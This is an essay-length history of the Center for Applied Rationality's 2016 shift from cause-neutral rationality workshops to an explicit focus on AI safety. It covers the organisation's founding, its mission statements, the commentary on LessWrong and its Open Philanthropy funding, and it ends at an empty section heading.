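# The Center for Applied Rationality's 2016 decision to focus on AI safety

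## CFAR before December 2016

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that develops and teaches techniques for thinking and making decisions better. From its founding in 2012, its main product was a residential workshop that lasted about four days, cost several thousand dollars, and was open to applicants of any profession or cause. In December 2016 Anna Salamon, one of its founders, announced on the discussion site LessWrong that CFAR's aim was now explicitly AI safety, meaning work to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing a catastrophe.

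How much the decision changed CFAR depends on what it had done and promised before. CFAR had not hidden its interest in AI, but it had also told donors and participants for several years, in various wordings, that it would teach people to think and let them choose which problems to work on.

Existential risk, the broader worry behind AI safety, is the risk of human extinction or of some permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to decide how their money and careers can do the most good. Some give to health programmes in poor countries, while others think existential risk comes first. An organisation that trains such people can adopt cause neutrality, which here means teaching them to think without favouring any one problem for them to work on. Its staff can still have their own opinions, and many at CFAR thought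 AI was the most likely candidate for the most important problem.

### From minicamps to a nonprofit

CFAR grew out of LessWrong and the Singularity Institute, a research organisation concerned with the risks of advanced AI that later renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). LessWrong's core texts were the Sequences, a long series of essays on reasoning by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's best-known researcher. In 2011 people around the institute began teaching this kind of material in person, at events they called minicamps. The first ran from 28 May to 4 June 2011, according to Rice and Naik's *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality*; a longer "Rationality Boot Camp" ran from mid-June into August.

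Salamon had advertised the first event as a "Mini-camp on Rationality, Awesomeness, and Existential Risk". She advertised three more for the summer of 2012, the year CFAR opened, as "Minicamps on Rationality and Awesomeness", dropping existential risk from the title. Two titles are only weak evidence of a change in focus.

The organisers also tried to measure whether the early minicamps helped. They randomly admitted 15 applicants and kept 17 as controls, and a year later saw no visible rise in income, happiness or exercise among those admitted. Staff reported this result around CFAR's winter fundraising post, *Why CFAR?* (2013), and cautioned that so small a study could have detected only very large effects.

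The nonprofit that became CFAR was registered in July 2011 as the Feynman Foundation. A staff member told a donor in 2013 that "some folk" had filed the papers "just in case", because tax-exempt status takes so long to get. Julia Galef, who had a degree in statistics, was then a freelance journalist and podcast host in New York. In *My Story*, she recalls hearing in late 2011 that friends of friends in Berkeley had secured funding for a nonprofit to work out how to improve human rationality. After a few meetings, they invited her to move there and co-found it. The name Center for Applied Rationality first appeared in MIRI's progress report for April 2012, and the Feynman Foundation formally adopted it in July.

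EA Forum's *Center for Applied Rationality*, quoting CFAR's mission page, lists Salamon, Galef, Valentine Smith and Andrew Critch as the founders. New York magazine's *58 minutes with Julia Galef* (2021) describes Salamon as a mathematician, Critch as a research scientist and Smith, whose first name is Michael, as a maths and science educator. Galef was president until the end of 2016, and Salamon ran the organisation as executive director.

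### The workshop

In *Why CFAR's Mission?*, Salamon (2016) told a sceptical reader that before adopting the four-day format, CFAR had tried classes of one and three hours, day-long events, and multi-day events to which people commuted. It ran its first immersive workshop about six months in. Participants at residential events were far more likely to give high scores when asked how glad they were to have come. Salamon also thought conversations became more honest as the days went by. People began to ask whether they wanted to stay in careers they felt stuck in, and whether they could come to care about the world "even if they hadn't been born that way".

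These were loose impressions and satisfaction scores, as she more or less acknowledged, but they do show what workshops were like. People set aside their jobs and email for several days and reconsidered large questions about their lives with the instructors. The instructors' own views about which careers were important could therefore influence participants a good deal, which is partly why a promise of neutrality mattered.

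CFAR's *New applied rationality workshops (April, May, and July)* describes workshops held in rented retreat centres, with food, lodging and six weeks of one-on-one follow-up included in the fee. Participants worked in small groups that the staff reshuffled several times, and spent the evenings at parties, impromptu lessons and sessions they organised themselves. The fee was $3,400 without an optional day of practice. A hostile commenter on Salamon's January 2016 post put the price at "4 grand", so it had probably not changed much. Early workshops took about 25 people and later ones about 32, according to Rice and Naik's figures.

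Many participants had a background in science, technology or mathematics, as CFAR intended. A donor asked why it did not train politicians, who might one day write AI policy. Salamon replied that making politicians saner "sounds awesome" but was harder for CFAR than working with technically minded students. She added that CFAR had found financial aid for several would-be politicians and civil servants.

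One of the simplest techniques is "goal factoring", which New York magazine describes as breaking a goal into smaller pieces. In "double crux", two people who disagree look together for an underlying question on which both their opinions depend, instead of each arguing their own case. They choose a question whose answer would change one or both of their minds, then try to answer it. Salamon's practice examples ranged from trivia, such as how many barrels of oil the world sold in 1970 (without using the internet), to which charities are the most effective.

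Instructors also had people play the game alone. In *Why CFAR? The view from 2015*, the fundraising post of December 2015, CFAR's newly hired managing director, Pete Michaud, gave the example of someone who keeps arriving late but says they don't want to. Perhaps some part of that person misjudges how long things take, or doubts that being late does any harm. The person sets the two views against each other until they agree. Staff had found, "informally, anecdotally", that the same exercise could put people in touch with what was at stake in the world and help them care about it for longer. The curriculum therefore touched on motives, though Michaud added that it did not change anyone's goals.

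Afterwards participants joined an alumni network with a mailing list, a weekly practice evening at the CFAR office and a yearly reunion, which drew about 130 people in 2015. For many of them, the network was the part that lasted. Alumni were also the most likely to donate, volunteer as mentors and refer their friends.

### Fees and donations

In December 2013 CFAR told donors that their money was not subsidising the people who attended its workshops. The workshops brought in more than they cost, and the surplus went towards basic operations. But CFAR could not run them often enough to cover all its expenses, so it asked for donations to "keep the lights on", to pay for research on whether the training worked, and to fund free programmes. The main one was the Summer Program on Applied Rationality and Cognition (SPARC), a camp for mathematically gifted high-school students.

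According to its 2015 accounts, CFAR's operating costs averaged $40,000 a month, most of it payroll. Four standard workshops together cleared about $123,000 before counting staff time, roughly a quarter of the year's operating costs. A bit over half of the revenue that covered those costs came from donations, and the rest came from the workshops and a fee that MIRI paid CFAR for running a summer programme. CFAR said that small donors provided a large majority of its funding.

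Four workshops was fewer than the seven CFAR had run in 2013 or the nine in 2014. It had cut back on purpose, to make the workshops cheaper to run and to free staff for other programmes. For 2016, Michaud proposed a large expansion. CFAR would hire a sales manager, add on the order of 1,000 alumni in a single year, nearly ten times its usual number, and become "largely or maybe even entirely financially self-sustaining". He admitted that the plan depended on finding a very good salesperson, and that CFAR was further behind financially than it had been a year earlier.

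Twelve months before it announced a focus on AI safety, CFAR was asking donors to help it sell a general course on thinking to many more people.

### How CFAR described its purpose

In 2013 CFAR gave its long-term goal as producing people able and willing to deal with the problems that matter, "whatever the important problems turn out to be". It wanted a community that combined competence, epistemic rationality (skill at forming true beliefs) and do-gooding. AI came up mainly in connection with SPARC. CFAR argued that if AI proved dangerous over the coming century, some key figure in its development would quite likely have been a teenager with amazing maths scores, and a larger SPARC might reach that person early. CFAR presented this possibility as one example of why talented people are worth training.

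Some supporters valued CFAR because it was not committed to AI. One commenter on the 2013 post called it MIRI's "ultimate hedge" because, if MIRI turned out to have the wrong idea altogether, CFAR would have trained the people who would notice. This hedge would work only if the trainees were free to conclude that AI was not the problem. In another reply, someone apparently on the staff called it a priority to bring in good thinkers with different starting views and affiliations.

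CFAR described its mission in December 2015 much as it had in 2013. It said it aimed to help people develop abilities that would let them "meaningfully assist with the world's most important problems", and that better thinking would raise the odds of a good future "regardless of what the important problems turn out to be". Michaud wrote that clear thinking was the bottleneck whether a donor worried about existential risk, the million people who die every week, or the fact that nobody had gone past low Earth orbit since 1972.

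Most of the concrete plans later in the same post concerned AI safety. Michaud described the MIRI Summer Fellows Program, a training course for possible AI safety researchers, as where CFAR had first had a direct impact. He said CFAR would run the program again and hold an AI safety workshop for promising young AI researchers. If money allowed, it might also run summer camps to find talented high-school students "for training and recruitment into existential risk research". He closed by arguing that decisions made over the coming months would shape the field of AI risk, so the relevant training ought to start now. The staff's excitement about AI safety was clear from the full appeal, but not from the mission statement alone.

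Ten days later, on 2 January 2016, Salamon combined the two halves, writing that CFAR's mission was to make people saner and better at thinking, specifically "those who are most likely to actually usefully impact the world". This was narrower than the earlier versions because it focused on a small group of people instead of a broad community, though it still didn't name a cause.

Salamon used a comparison with sweeping floors to argue for training people's thinking, and not just their diligence or goodwill. Sweeping one floor takes somebody who can sweep. Sweeping 250 takes somebody energetic who will notice what works and get faster. The only hope of sweeping 10^25 is to invent a wholly new method, which takes accurate beliefs about how the world works. Salamon thought the world's biggest problems were of this last kind, and gave AI as her example. She claimed that "AI-related existential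 risk is among humanity's most important problems", and that well-meaning people who thought badly about it could push events in any direction.

She then asked what CFAR's relationship to existential risk should be, and her answer is the fullest statement of the policy before the change. Many of the staff suspected that AI risk offered huge potential for useful work, so CFAR was "focusing partly" on filling talent gaps in that field. One attraction was that CFAR could see whether a summer programme had helped AI safety research, but could hardly tell whether a workshop had been good for the world in general. But the focus had to remain on "high impact pathways, whatever those turn out to be", and it was important "that we do not propagandize for particular pre-set answers". Elsewhere in the post she ruled out emotional appeals on behalf of specific causes.

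CFAR's cause neutrality in early 2016 allowed it to talk openly about AI and to put more effort into some causes than others. It had just split into two teams. Core, under Michaud, would scale up the workshops, while Labs, under Salamon, would work with smaller numbers of people "poised to impact existential risk (mainly)". The mission statement and the promise about how CFAR would treat the people it taught remained neutral. The December announcement should be compared with these two, since a partial focus on AI was already public policy.

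A few readers in January 2016 suspected that CFAR's neutrality was already a formality. One of them, puzzled that CFAR preferred crash courses to spaced practice, suggested that it might be optimising for something other than spreading rationality without saying what. Salamon replied about the teaching method but not about this suggestion, which her post had arguably already addressed. Another reader, Ilya Shpitser, objected that CFAR seemed to count a workshop as a success if it found one person to work on very theoretical decision theory, a subject close to MIRI's research. He found this "slightly misleading as far as what CFAR is really about".

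All of these texts appeared on LessWrong, where most readers already knew about AI risk. People who found CFAR through the general press probably had less warning. The *Wall Street Journal* published "More Rational Resolutions" on 31 December 2013. In May 2016, *Vice* wrote about a workshop "That Teaches People to Think More Like Computers" and described CFAR as an organisation that wanted to help humans make better choices.

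## What CFAR announced and the reasons it gave

Salamon set out the new focus in three LessWrong posts between 3 and 12 December 2016. In the first, she described and argued for it. A week later she linked to a new mission statement on CFAR's website, and two days after that she answered people who had told her they wanted CFAR to stay neutral.

*CFAR's new focus, and AI Safety* (Salamon, 2016) discusses the state of CFAR before turning to AI. Salamon wrote that the staff had spent the past few months working towards "a simple clear mission and an organization that actually works". She compared this with the Singularity Institute under Luke Muehlhauser, where, in her view, a simple structure replaced chaos and effort turned into progress more easily. CFAR, she wrote, would also have to become "intelligible". She promised to write later about what had caused the change of mission and "the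 extent to which it is in fact a change".

CFAR most likely changed its description of itself because the old one had become confusing to outsiders, and probably to the staff as well. The need for better thinkers in AI safety could justify CFAR's choice of whom to train without requiring it to describe itself differently. CFAR had already said in January that it was "focusing partly" on AI risk, and it could have kept adding AI programmes under the old mission.

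CFAR based its new mission on a strong concern for AI safety and for otherwise "increasing the odds that humanity reaches the stars". It believed such efforts were limited mostly by collective epistemology, meaning how well a group forms true beliefs together, rather than by a shortage of supporters. So it would try to improve both individual thinking and the habits and social ties that let people think together, among the fairly small groups working on existential risk.

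In a footnote, Salamon explained that "we believe" in these sentences meant that CFAR was planning and acting as though the claims were true, not that every member of staff believed them. Similarly, she wrote, if CFAR promises you a T-shirt, the promise comes from the organisation and not from each person who works there. She wanted staff to be free to follow the evidence wherever it went while CFAR as a whole stayed predictable.

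### The case for training a few people

Salamon did not number her premises, but taken together the posts give roughly this argument:

  1. If humanity invents general AI, it will matter enormously.
  2. Poor collective epistemology holds AI safety back more than a lack of supporters does.
  3. CFAR can teach people to think better, alone and together.
  4. CFAR is small and cannot train everyone.

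Conclusion: CFAR should train the few people who are well placed to help.

Salamon relied on *Superintelligence*, a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, for her claim that AI was important. Bostrom argues that machines much more intelligent than people could come to decide humanity's future, and that people need to work out how to control such machines before building them. CFAR's "working model" roughly agreed with his, and Salamon offered readers who didn't already accept his argument only a reference to the book. She gave no date or probability for general AI, and wrote only of what would follow if someone "at some point" invented it. She mentioned that *The Economist*, *Newsweek*, President Obama and an open letter with eight thousand signatures had all recently taken up AI safety, to make the point that CFAR had got to the subject earlier and had already been "backchaining" from it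 in part, which means choosing what to do now by reasoning backwards from a goal.

The argument depends more on the claim about collective epistemology, which is also more unusual, because campaigners normally assume that their cause needs more supporters. Salamon thought extra supporters would do little for AI safety if they had picked up a "spreadable viewpoint" without the reasoning that led to it, because making a safe AI is "a research problem" and nobody yet had opinions that others could copy to solve it. Someone who has only copied a conclusion won't be much help once it turns out to be wrong or the next question comes up.

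This argument against recruiting for its own sake seems sound to me-too enthusiasts and sceptics alike. It is weaker as evidence that bad group thinking was the main obstacle, because Salamon compared this obstacle with only one alternative. AI safety might also have been short of money, technical skill or ideas. She offered no survey of the field and no examples of projects that had failed because people reasoned badly together. Alluding to the satirical newspaper *The Onion*, she did report that after "some looking" CFAR had found no extremely competent group behind the scenes that had everything under control.

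Some readers suggested other bottlenecks. Alyssa Vance, replying to Salamon, guessed that CFAR and the people around it would do better to practise coming up with hypotheses. A friend of hers had proposed founding a new country in Antarctica by using nuclear power plants to melt the ice. Vance thought the idea was stupid because the warmed air would blow away and pull in more cold air, but about six months later the friend had thought of a profitable business and started it. She doubted that most people around CFAR would have come up with the Antarctic plan. Salamon said she would consider the suggestion.

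Another reader, commenting on the third post, questioned whether AI experts lacked thinking skills. This reader thought that anyone who knows a lot about AI has already learned a hard subject, and that knowledge of a field counts for far more than general reasoning ability. If AI safety raised philosophical problems, the reader thought the obvious remedy was to bring AI experts together with philosophers, much as medical ethics brings doctors together with philosophers.

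CFAR might have had its own evidence on one point, whether it could teach people to think better. In January Salamon had listed visible results among the attractions of AI safety work, but in the December announcement she assumed that the teaching worked and gave no results to show it. A week later a reader of the mission statement asked how two of CFAR's specialised events, "CFAR for ML Researchers" (ML is machine learning) and the "Workshop on AI Safety Strategy", had turned out.

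Commenters on the third post argued about this using a story from Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist who studied the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long one's own projects will take. Kahneman once led a team writing a high-school course on judgement and decision-making, which its members estimated would take about two years. He then asked the team's curriculum expert about similar groups and learned that about 40 per cent had never finished and the rest had taken at least seven years. The team carried on anyway and took eight years.

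The reader who told the story thought it showed that experts can understand an error and still make it, so being good at AI doesn't guarantee thinking well in general. Someone else concluded that if even Kahneman fell for the planning fallacy, teachers of rationality might not improve anybody. A third person replied that training might make people less prone to the error without making them immune. Another comment criticized CFAR's choice of customers, saying it could be making a fortune from software companies if it could reliably reduce the planning fallacy. All of these arguments relied on a single anecdote, and none provided evidence about the effect of CFAR's own courses.

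Even a reader who opposed the new focus agreed that CFAR was too small to do everything. CFAR had also had to choose whom to teach before. One person remembered CFAR explaining at a 2014 effective altruism conference that it could teach only so many people, so it looked for some combination of rationality, altruism and competence, and hoped that participants would pick up from one another whatever they lacked. (The same person admitted to having only one clear memory of this.) In 2016 the choice depended more on what people might do about AI.

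Salamon named three groups and wrote that CFAR had already "been focusing on them". The first was graduate students, researchers, project managers and others in AI and machine learning who cared about the problem and were interested in thinking better. The second was students and others connected with effective altruism who wanted a career that would do the most good. The third was "rationality geeks", people seriously trying to understand how thinking works and how to make it work in subjects as confusing as AI safety.

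She suspected that these people could do most for humanity's chances of survival "per dollar of CFAR's present efforts", though she said this was "partly a statement about us". In the third post, her test was whether someone would do more for AI safety with better rationality skills and could train those skills with CFAR. The second condition rules out many powerful people. When someone asked for examples of people in a position to affect AI safety, another commenter suggested Elon Musk, Peter Thiel, and people who worked or might work at the AI company DeepMind. The questioner wondered how CFAR would sell rationality training to them, since it presumably couldn't tell them that they didn't know how to win.

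The argument applies least well to the rationality geeks, since Salamon did not claim that they held important positions in AI or soon would. They seem to be on the list because CFAR needed people to help it invent and test its techniques.

She asked readers who belonged to none of the groups whether they would rather have bad rationality skills themselves or "be killed by a scientist or policy-maker who also had bad rationality skills". She was joking, but her argument for giving up breadth was that most people would benefit more from someone else's training than from their own, provided CFAR had picked the right people to train.

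### Brier boosting

Salamon wrote that CFAR was tempted to promote its own views about AI but "force[d]" itself to resist. She used "signal boosting" to mean persuading others to drop their ideas about AI safety strategy and adopt CFAR's, and noted that people often call this "raising awareness" or "outreach". CFAR would instead spread "general-purpose thinking skills, not our current opinions", and she hoped that those skills would then snowball from person to person among those who mattered for AI. She called this Brier boosting, after the Brier score, a measure of how accurate someone's forecasts are.

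The promise covered only CFAR's "favorite current models of AI Safety strategy", such as which research to do or how to approach governments. It did not cover the opinion that AI safety deserved the effort at all, which CFAR was now announcing on its own behalf. Brier boosting by itself did not repeat Salamon's January promise not to push ready-made answers about which problems were important, though her third post partly did.

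Jonah Sinick objected to the name, though he called his points nitpicks. The Brier score of a yes-or-no forecast is the squared difference between the probability given and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores zero, so boosting your Brier score would mean forecasting less accurately.

Sinick had a more serious complaint about small probabilities. Suppose four people forecast an event and it happens. The table gives each person's Brier score and their penalty under the logarithmic rule he preferred, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability they gave the event.

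| Forecast | Brier score | Logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.92 |
| 0.01 | 0.98 | 4.61 |
| 0.000001 | 1.00 | 13.82 |

When the event happens, the Brier score differs by 0.11 between forecasts of 0.5 and 0.4, but by only about 0.02 between forecasts of one in a hundred and one in a million. Most of us would say that 0.4 was only slightly worse than 0.5, and that one in a million was far worse than one in a hundred. The logarithmic rule matches that judgment, with gaps of 0.22 and 9.21.

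He also showed that the Brier score can change when a forecaster rewords a prediction. Suppose a basketball player is about to take three free throws. One observer gives each shot a 0.9 chance of going in. Another accepts that estimate but forecasts only the chance that all three go in, which is 0.9³, or 0.729. If the player makes all three, the first observer's score is 3 × 0.1² = 0.03 and the second's is 0.271², or about 0.073, although they believed the same thing. Their logarithmic penalties are identical, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms.

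None of this affected CFAR's plans. Under either rule, forecasters do best on average by stating the probability they really believe, which is the honesty Salamon wanted to encourage. But the point about small probabilities matters in discussions of existential risk, where people often disagree about whether a catastrophe has a one-in-a-hundred or a one-in-a-million chance. Those two forecasts would get almost the same Brier score, even if the catastrophe happened.

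A commenter called Academian, who had used logarithmic scoring when designing the Credence Game, agreed with Sinick and proposed "score boosting", "signal filtering" or "signal vetting". Salamon asked whether anyone had a name that contrasted with "raising awareness" or "outreach", so she evidently cared more about the contrast than the mathematics. Sarah Constantin observed that helping people find the truth instead of telling them what to believe was already called the Socratic method. That name's drawback was that it made people think of questions and answers.

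Vance's comment about hypotheses raises a problem that a better scoring rule would not fix. Any forecasting score grades the probabilities people give to possibilities somebody has already thought of. If safe AI is a research problem on which nobody has opinions that others can copy, the field also needs possibilities nobody has thought of yet. Salamon probably meant "Brier" as shorthand for truth-seeking in general, which can include invention, but the term suggests the part of truth-seeking that is easiest to grade.

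### The mission statement

On 10 December Salamon posted *CFAR’s new mission statement (on our website)*. In it, CFAR described its work as training a few people it believed were unusually well placed to do good in the world. The second bullet point mentioned existential risk and AI safety without defining them, and a reader who pointed this out was told that CFAR would add links.

A year after asking donors to fund a large expansion of its workshops, CFAR stressed that it meant to train few people. One reader asked for evidence that these people were better placed than anyone else with the same IQ in a rich country.

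Another reader found the text full of jargon, although Salamon had said a week earlier that CFAR needed to be intelligible. The reader listed examples from the opening paragraphs, among them "original seeing", "original making", "thinker/doer" and "know the right passwords". Someone else thought the text read less like a mission statement than like "Anna's thoughts on CFAR's identity", and suggested a shorter version in which CFAR would want to develop a community with high standards of reasoning and good rationality tools, "at least part of which" worked on reducing existential risk from AI. The same reader expected Salamon to say that the shorter version had the wrong emphasis.

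The statement also compared CFAR to a driver who has decided to go a certain distance before turning back. Such a driver shouldn't slow down just because the direction might be wrong, and CFAR could likewise commit fully to a course it was unsure of. One commenter objected that a driver can take only one road at a time, while CFAR could go in "at least nine" directions at once if it wanted to.

Which of them was right depends on how CFAR's results change as it concentrates its effort. CFAR should divide its effort among several causes if each extra workshop for AI researchers achieves less than the one before, but it should choose one cause if a small staff does nothing well until it concentrates on one thing. Salamon's premise that CFAR was small favours concentration but doesn't settle the question, because CFAR had already been running general and AI-focused programmes side by side.

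CFAR has since replaced this text. CFAR's *Mission* now mentions AI once, between bioengineered weapons and climate change, as an example of a problem that human intelligence will create. It describes CFAR as "an arena where rationality geeks can come trade notes about how our minds work".

### What would remain of cause neutrality

In the days after the first post, several people told Salamon that they too thought AI safety was incredibly important, and that this was why CFAR should stay neutral. They thought an explicit focus on AI might put off the varied participants they hoped CFAR would attract. Salamon replied on 12 December with *Further discussion of CFAR’s focus on AI safety*, in which she separated the parts of cause neutrality that CFAR could keep from those it could not or would not.

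She made three commitments about how CFAR would treat the people it taught:

  - CFAR would include all the information that participants, from where they stood, would want to have. This applied even if the staff thought some of it misleading, or expected it to pull people towards the "wrong" conclusions.

  - It would try to introduce participants to skilled thinkers they would want to talk to, whatever those thinkers' views, and let participants develop their own values and arguments regardless of which side they ended up on.

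  - It would treat each student as that student would wish, given his or her initial beliefs and values. Salamon used the phrase "extrapolated volition", which roughly means what a person would want after knowing more and thinking it through.

The test for the last commitment was that CFAR should do nothing that would "work less well if the algorithm behind it were known". A conversation would fail this test if it moved someone towards AI safety only because that person had not noticed its purpose. Workshops should also be something that good people with varied views would still want to take part in after reflecting on them.

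One reader did not understand the commitment about information, and another explained it with an example. Bob, a libertarian, asks Alice, a social democrat, what she knows about a question of government policy. She could give him only the evidence for her own side, everything relevant that she knows, or whatever someone with Bob's preconceptions would find credible. Alice would be tempted to do the first, and the reader understood CFAR to be promising one of the other two. The reply was "Yes. Or will seriously attempt this, at least", with the explanation that cooperation and good thinking seemed to require it.

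These promises covered much of what people had wanted from neutrality. A workshop participant who cared most about global poverty could expect honest information and no manipulation. But the promises also relied heavily on the staff's judgement, since a participant could hardly know what an instructor had decided to leave out.

CFAR would no longer be neutral about whom it sought out. Salamon reasoned that once AI safety was the aim, CFAR had to work backwards from it to decide who was worth training. CFAR also would not pretend to have no view of its own. One reader, responding to the first item on Salamon's list of things CFAR would refuse to do, agreed that staff should not pretend to lack opinions and that an organisation should not hide the opinions it has. This reader still thought CFAR should take as few official positions as it could, and asked it to mention its promise about information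 even in short mission statements, because so few organisations make such a promise. Others thought that choosing participants by cause would distort what CFAR learned about thinking, however fairly it treated them once they arrived.

### Salamon's admission

The third post also had a section on how the mission had changed. In a footnote, Salamon wrote that in her opinion she had "goofed this up historically in several instances", above all with Valentine Smith and Julia Galef, who had joined in 2012 "with the intention to create a cause-neutral rationality organization".

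The footnote shows that half of CFAR's founding group had come to build a neutral organisation, so neutrality had been more than a way of presenting CFAR to donors and participants. Salamon accepted that she had not dealt with those founders as she should have.

She explained that most such gaps between what people say and what they do come from "lack of planning rather than strategic deviousness", as when someone tells a friend that a project will be done by Tuesday and then doesn't do it. She thought her own mistakes were mostly of this kind, and she expected to do better now that CFAR had "a simpler and clearer mission".

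The admission is good evidence that something went wrong, because Salamon had little to gain by making it up. It is weaker evidence of why, because she was judging her own motives and did not say what she had told Smith and Galef or when she realised that CFAR was going another way. The comparison with a late project also leaves out how long the problem can go unnoticed. A friend finds out on Wednesday that the work isn't done, but a co-founder might take years to notice that an organisation has changed its purpose.

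### What was to change in practice

After the first post, a commenter called orthonormal asked what would happen to the workshops for the educated public. If CFAR dropped or de-emphasised them, orthonormal hoped that somebody else would take them over with CFAR's help. Salamon replied that the workshops would continue, "at least for now", with "less direct focus". They would probably get about as much development time as before, even if CFAR emphasised more targeted programmes.

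She gave two reasons. CFAR valued an independent rationality community, because "varied folks doing varied things" made the art of thinking better and more honest. CFAR also still depended on the workshops for part of its operating budget, so it could not have dropped its general course without finding the money elsewhere.

As for others taking over, Salamon said that CFAR was working to set up instructor training, had long encouraged mentors and alumni to run their own events, and was glad to help. She also pointed to Kaj Sotala, who seemed to be developing training material for others to use. Another reader had suggested that CFAR stay with general rationality and that something new take on the thinking needed for AI safety. This reader learned from a reply that Galef would launch a small spin-off called Convergence, and was pleased, but thought its remit too specialised to address most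 of the concern.

CFAR would also keep running what Salamon called "explore" workshops, if it could fund them, to fill gaps in its techniques. It would plan only some of these by working backwards from AI safety. "Play is generative of a full rationality art", she wrote. CFAR would also sometimes aim programmes more narrowly at particular high-impact groups.

The new focus did not restrict CFAR to technical researchers. A reader of the third post asked whether to send CFAR people they knew in policy, management and networking who would work on important parts of the AI safety problem but would never do research at a place like MIRI. The reply was that CFAR would "love to help those people train".

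Salamon's first post described the direction CFAR meant to take but gave no budget, number of workshops or date for any change. Donors therefore had no figures they could later use to check whether CFAR had followed through.

### "Explicitly AI Safety"

CFAR held an open house on the day of the first post. After talking to people there, Salamon added a clarifying postscript that began "Even though our aim is explicitly AI Safety...", a phrase that sums up the decision. She wrote that CFAR still needed an art of rationality, and a community of rationality geeks to support it, and would keep investing "at least some" in that community. She was reassuring people who cared about general rationality, and mentioned the AI safety aim only as a concession.

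She later told a reader that she agreed framing was important and had deleted an old postscript, most likely this one, since an early copy of the post has no other. One commenter on *CFAR's new focus, and AI Safety* thought that what she wrote was more reasonable than what she seemed to imply, and found the title easy to misread as "CFAR's new focus: AI Safety". Another said they had misread it that way.

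On 16 December, Zolayvar (2016) posted the proposition *CFAR should explicitly focus on AI safety* for discussion. She wrote that CFAR had historically been cause-neutral and had recently revised its mission "to partly be focused on AI safety efforts in particular". Salamon replied that she wanted a "wrong question button". The aim she proposed instead was "Rationality for its own sake, for the sake of existential risk", and she called this "totally different". She added that she had not figured out how to say this clearly and would welcome help.

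The formula can be read sensibly, though it sounds contradictory. A government can fund pure mathematics because some of it will turn out to be useful, and still tell the mathematicians to ignore usefulness because it thinks they'll do better mathematics that way. Salamon's remark about play suggests something similar. Existential risk was the reason CFAR existed, but staff who judged every exercise by its value to AI safety might never find the techniques that AI safety needed.

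On this reading, CFAR had a purpose and a working method, and "explicitly AI Safety" described only the purpose. The formula doesn't specify which takes priority when they compete, for instance when CFAR can staff only one more event and must choose between AI researchers and a mixed group of curious people. When Eric Rogstad asked whether the wording of the proposition was misleading, Salamon said that it was hard to reply to and that it pushed people into arguing over whether the claim was true or false. She wanted them to ask what it meant and whether there was some third alternative.

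## What the funders paid for

When Salamon announced the new focus in December 2016, CFAR was five months into a two-year grant of $1,035,000 from Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker that had made AI risk one of its priorities and has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving. The grant documents make it more likely that the money influenced the decision indirectly than that CFAR changed its mission to please a major funder. Open Philanthropy did not ask CFAR to focus on AI safety in any of the published terms, but the grant let CFAR give up its plan to sell workshops to many more people.

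### The July 2016 grant

Open Philanthropy divided the grant into $915,000 for workshops and organisational improvements and $120,000 for EuroSPARC, a European trial of the SPARC summer camp. CFAR planned to spend the money roughly as follows:

| Item | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Organisational improvements | $360,000 | $360,000 |
| Workshop scholarships | $100,000 | none |
| EuroSPARC 2016 | $120,000 | none |
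| Half the pay of one new employee | $47,500 | $47,500 |
| Total | $627,500 | $407,500 |

About 70 per cent of the grant, $720,000, was for improving how CFAR was run. CFAR wanted to raise salaries, hire an executive assistant and someone to handle operations, and pay outsiders to do its accounts. It also wanted its senior staff to spend less time on sales. A new employee would split their time equally between CFAR's operations and SPARC's logistics, with half their pay covered by an earlier grant to SPARC. EuroSPARC would bring ten instructors and roughly 20 students together for eight days, free of charge.

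The scholarships were a small part of the total, and no budget line was for AI safety. But the scholarships were closest to what Open Philanthropy hoped to get from CFAR. Open Philanthropy wanted some workshop participants to change their career plans to do more good, perhaps by working on global catastrophic risks or for EA organisations, or as scientists or entrepreneurs.

Excluding EuroSPARC, the first year's share came to $507,500, more than the roughly $480,000 it had cost to run CFAR in 2015. Open Philanthropy thought CFAR was poorly funded compared with many other EA organisations. CFAR's winter 2015 fundraiser had gone "relatively poorly" and left it with very small reserves. Open Philanthropy also doubted that anyone else would pay for organisational improvements on this scale.

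### Why Open Philanthropy paid

Open Philanthropy wrote that CFAR's management and operations were "below the standards that we normally expect from our grantees". It had seen only limited improvement in two years, with the possible exception of the 2015 MIRI Summer Fellows Program. Two months earlier, in *Center for Applied Rationality — SPARC* (2016), Open Philanthropy's main reservation about paying for a logistics manager had been that the manager would work for CFAR.

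It gave the money anyway because it believed that CFAR shared its values and had some success in bringing talented people to causes that effective altruists favour, AI risk in particular, and it wanted CFAR to bring in more. It also understood that lack of money was a large part of what held CFAR back, and that CFAR could use a grant to fix its organisational weaknesses.

This argument is reasonable if CFAR was good at finding and training people and bad mainly at administration, since it could use the money to hire accountants. It is less convincing if the same people would keep managing CFAR in the same way. CFAR more or less conceded part of this in its notice *Grant from Open Philanthropy Project*, where it said it suspected that it should have done some of the work on accounting and staff roles earlier.

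Open Philanthropy said its "primary interest" in the workshops came from its belief that they introduced people to effective altruism or strengthened their ties to it. By contrast, it described CFAR as "particularly interested in growing the talent pipeline" for work on AI risk, meaning the process of finding people, training them and bringing them into jobs in the field. The two interests overlapped a good deal, because AI risk was one of Open Philanthropy's own focus areas.

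In *Our Progress in 2016 and Plans for 2017*, Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky listed the CFAR and SPARC grants under effective altruism and a grant to MIRI under AI risk, a category worth about $11 million that year. If Open Philanthropy had regarded CFAR mainly as an AI safety organisation, it would presumably have put CFAR under AI risk too.

The funder did want to know what CFAR was doing for AI safety. Two of its six sets of follow-up questions were about whether CFAR's programmes had led to new hires at MIRI, and whether other groups working on AI risk had found staff or donors through CFAR. It thought the field needed more people with experience in AI or machine learning, and worried that CFAR might attract mainly people without it.

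For renewal after the first year, Open Philanthropy planned to check whether CFAR had:

  - published measures of its impact, especially on significant changes of plan by alumni

  - improved its accounting and financial reports

  - sent quarterly updates to supporters and quarterly financial reports to its board, and put annual reviews and plans on its website

  - improved its fundraising, for example with a better donor database and open house events

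The funder would probably renew its grant if CFAR managed these things, and might also renew it for an unexpected achievement. An organisation that stayed neutral between causes could have met every item on the list.

### The evidence that CFAR worked

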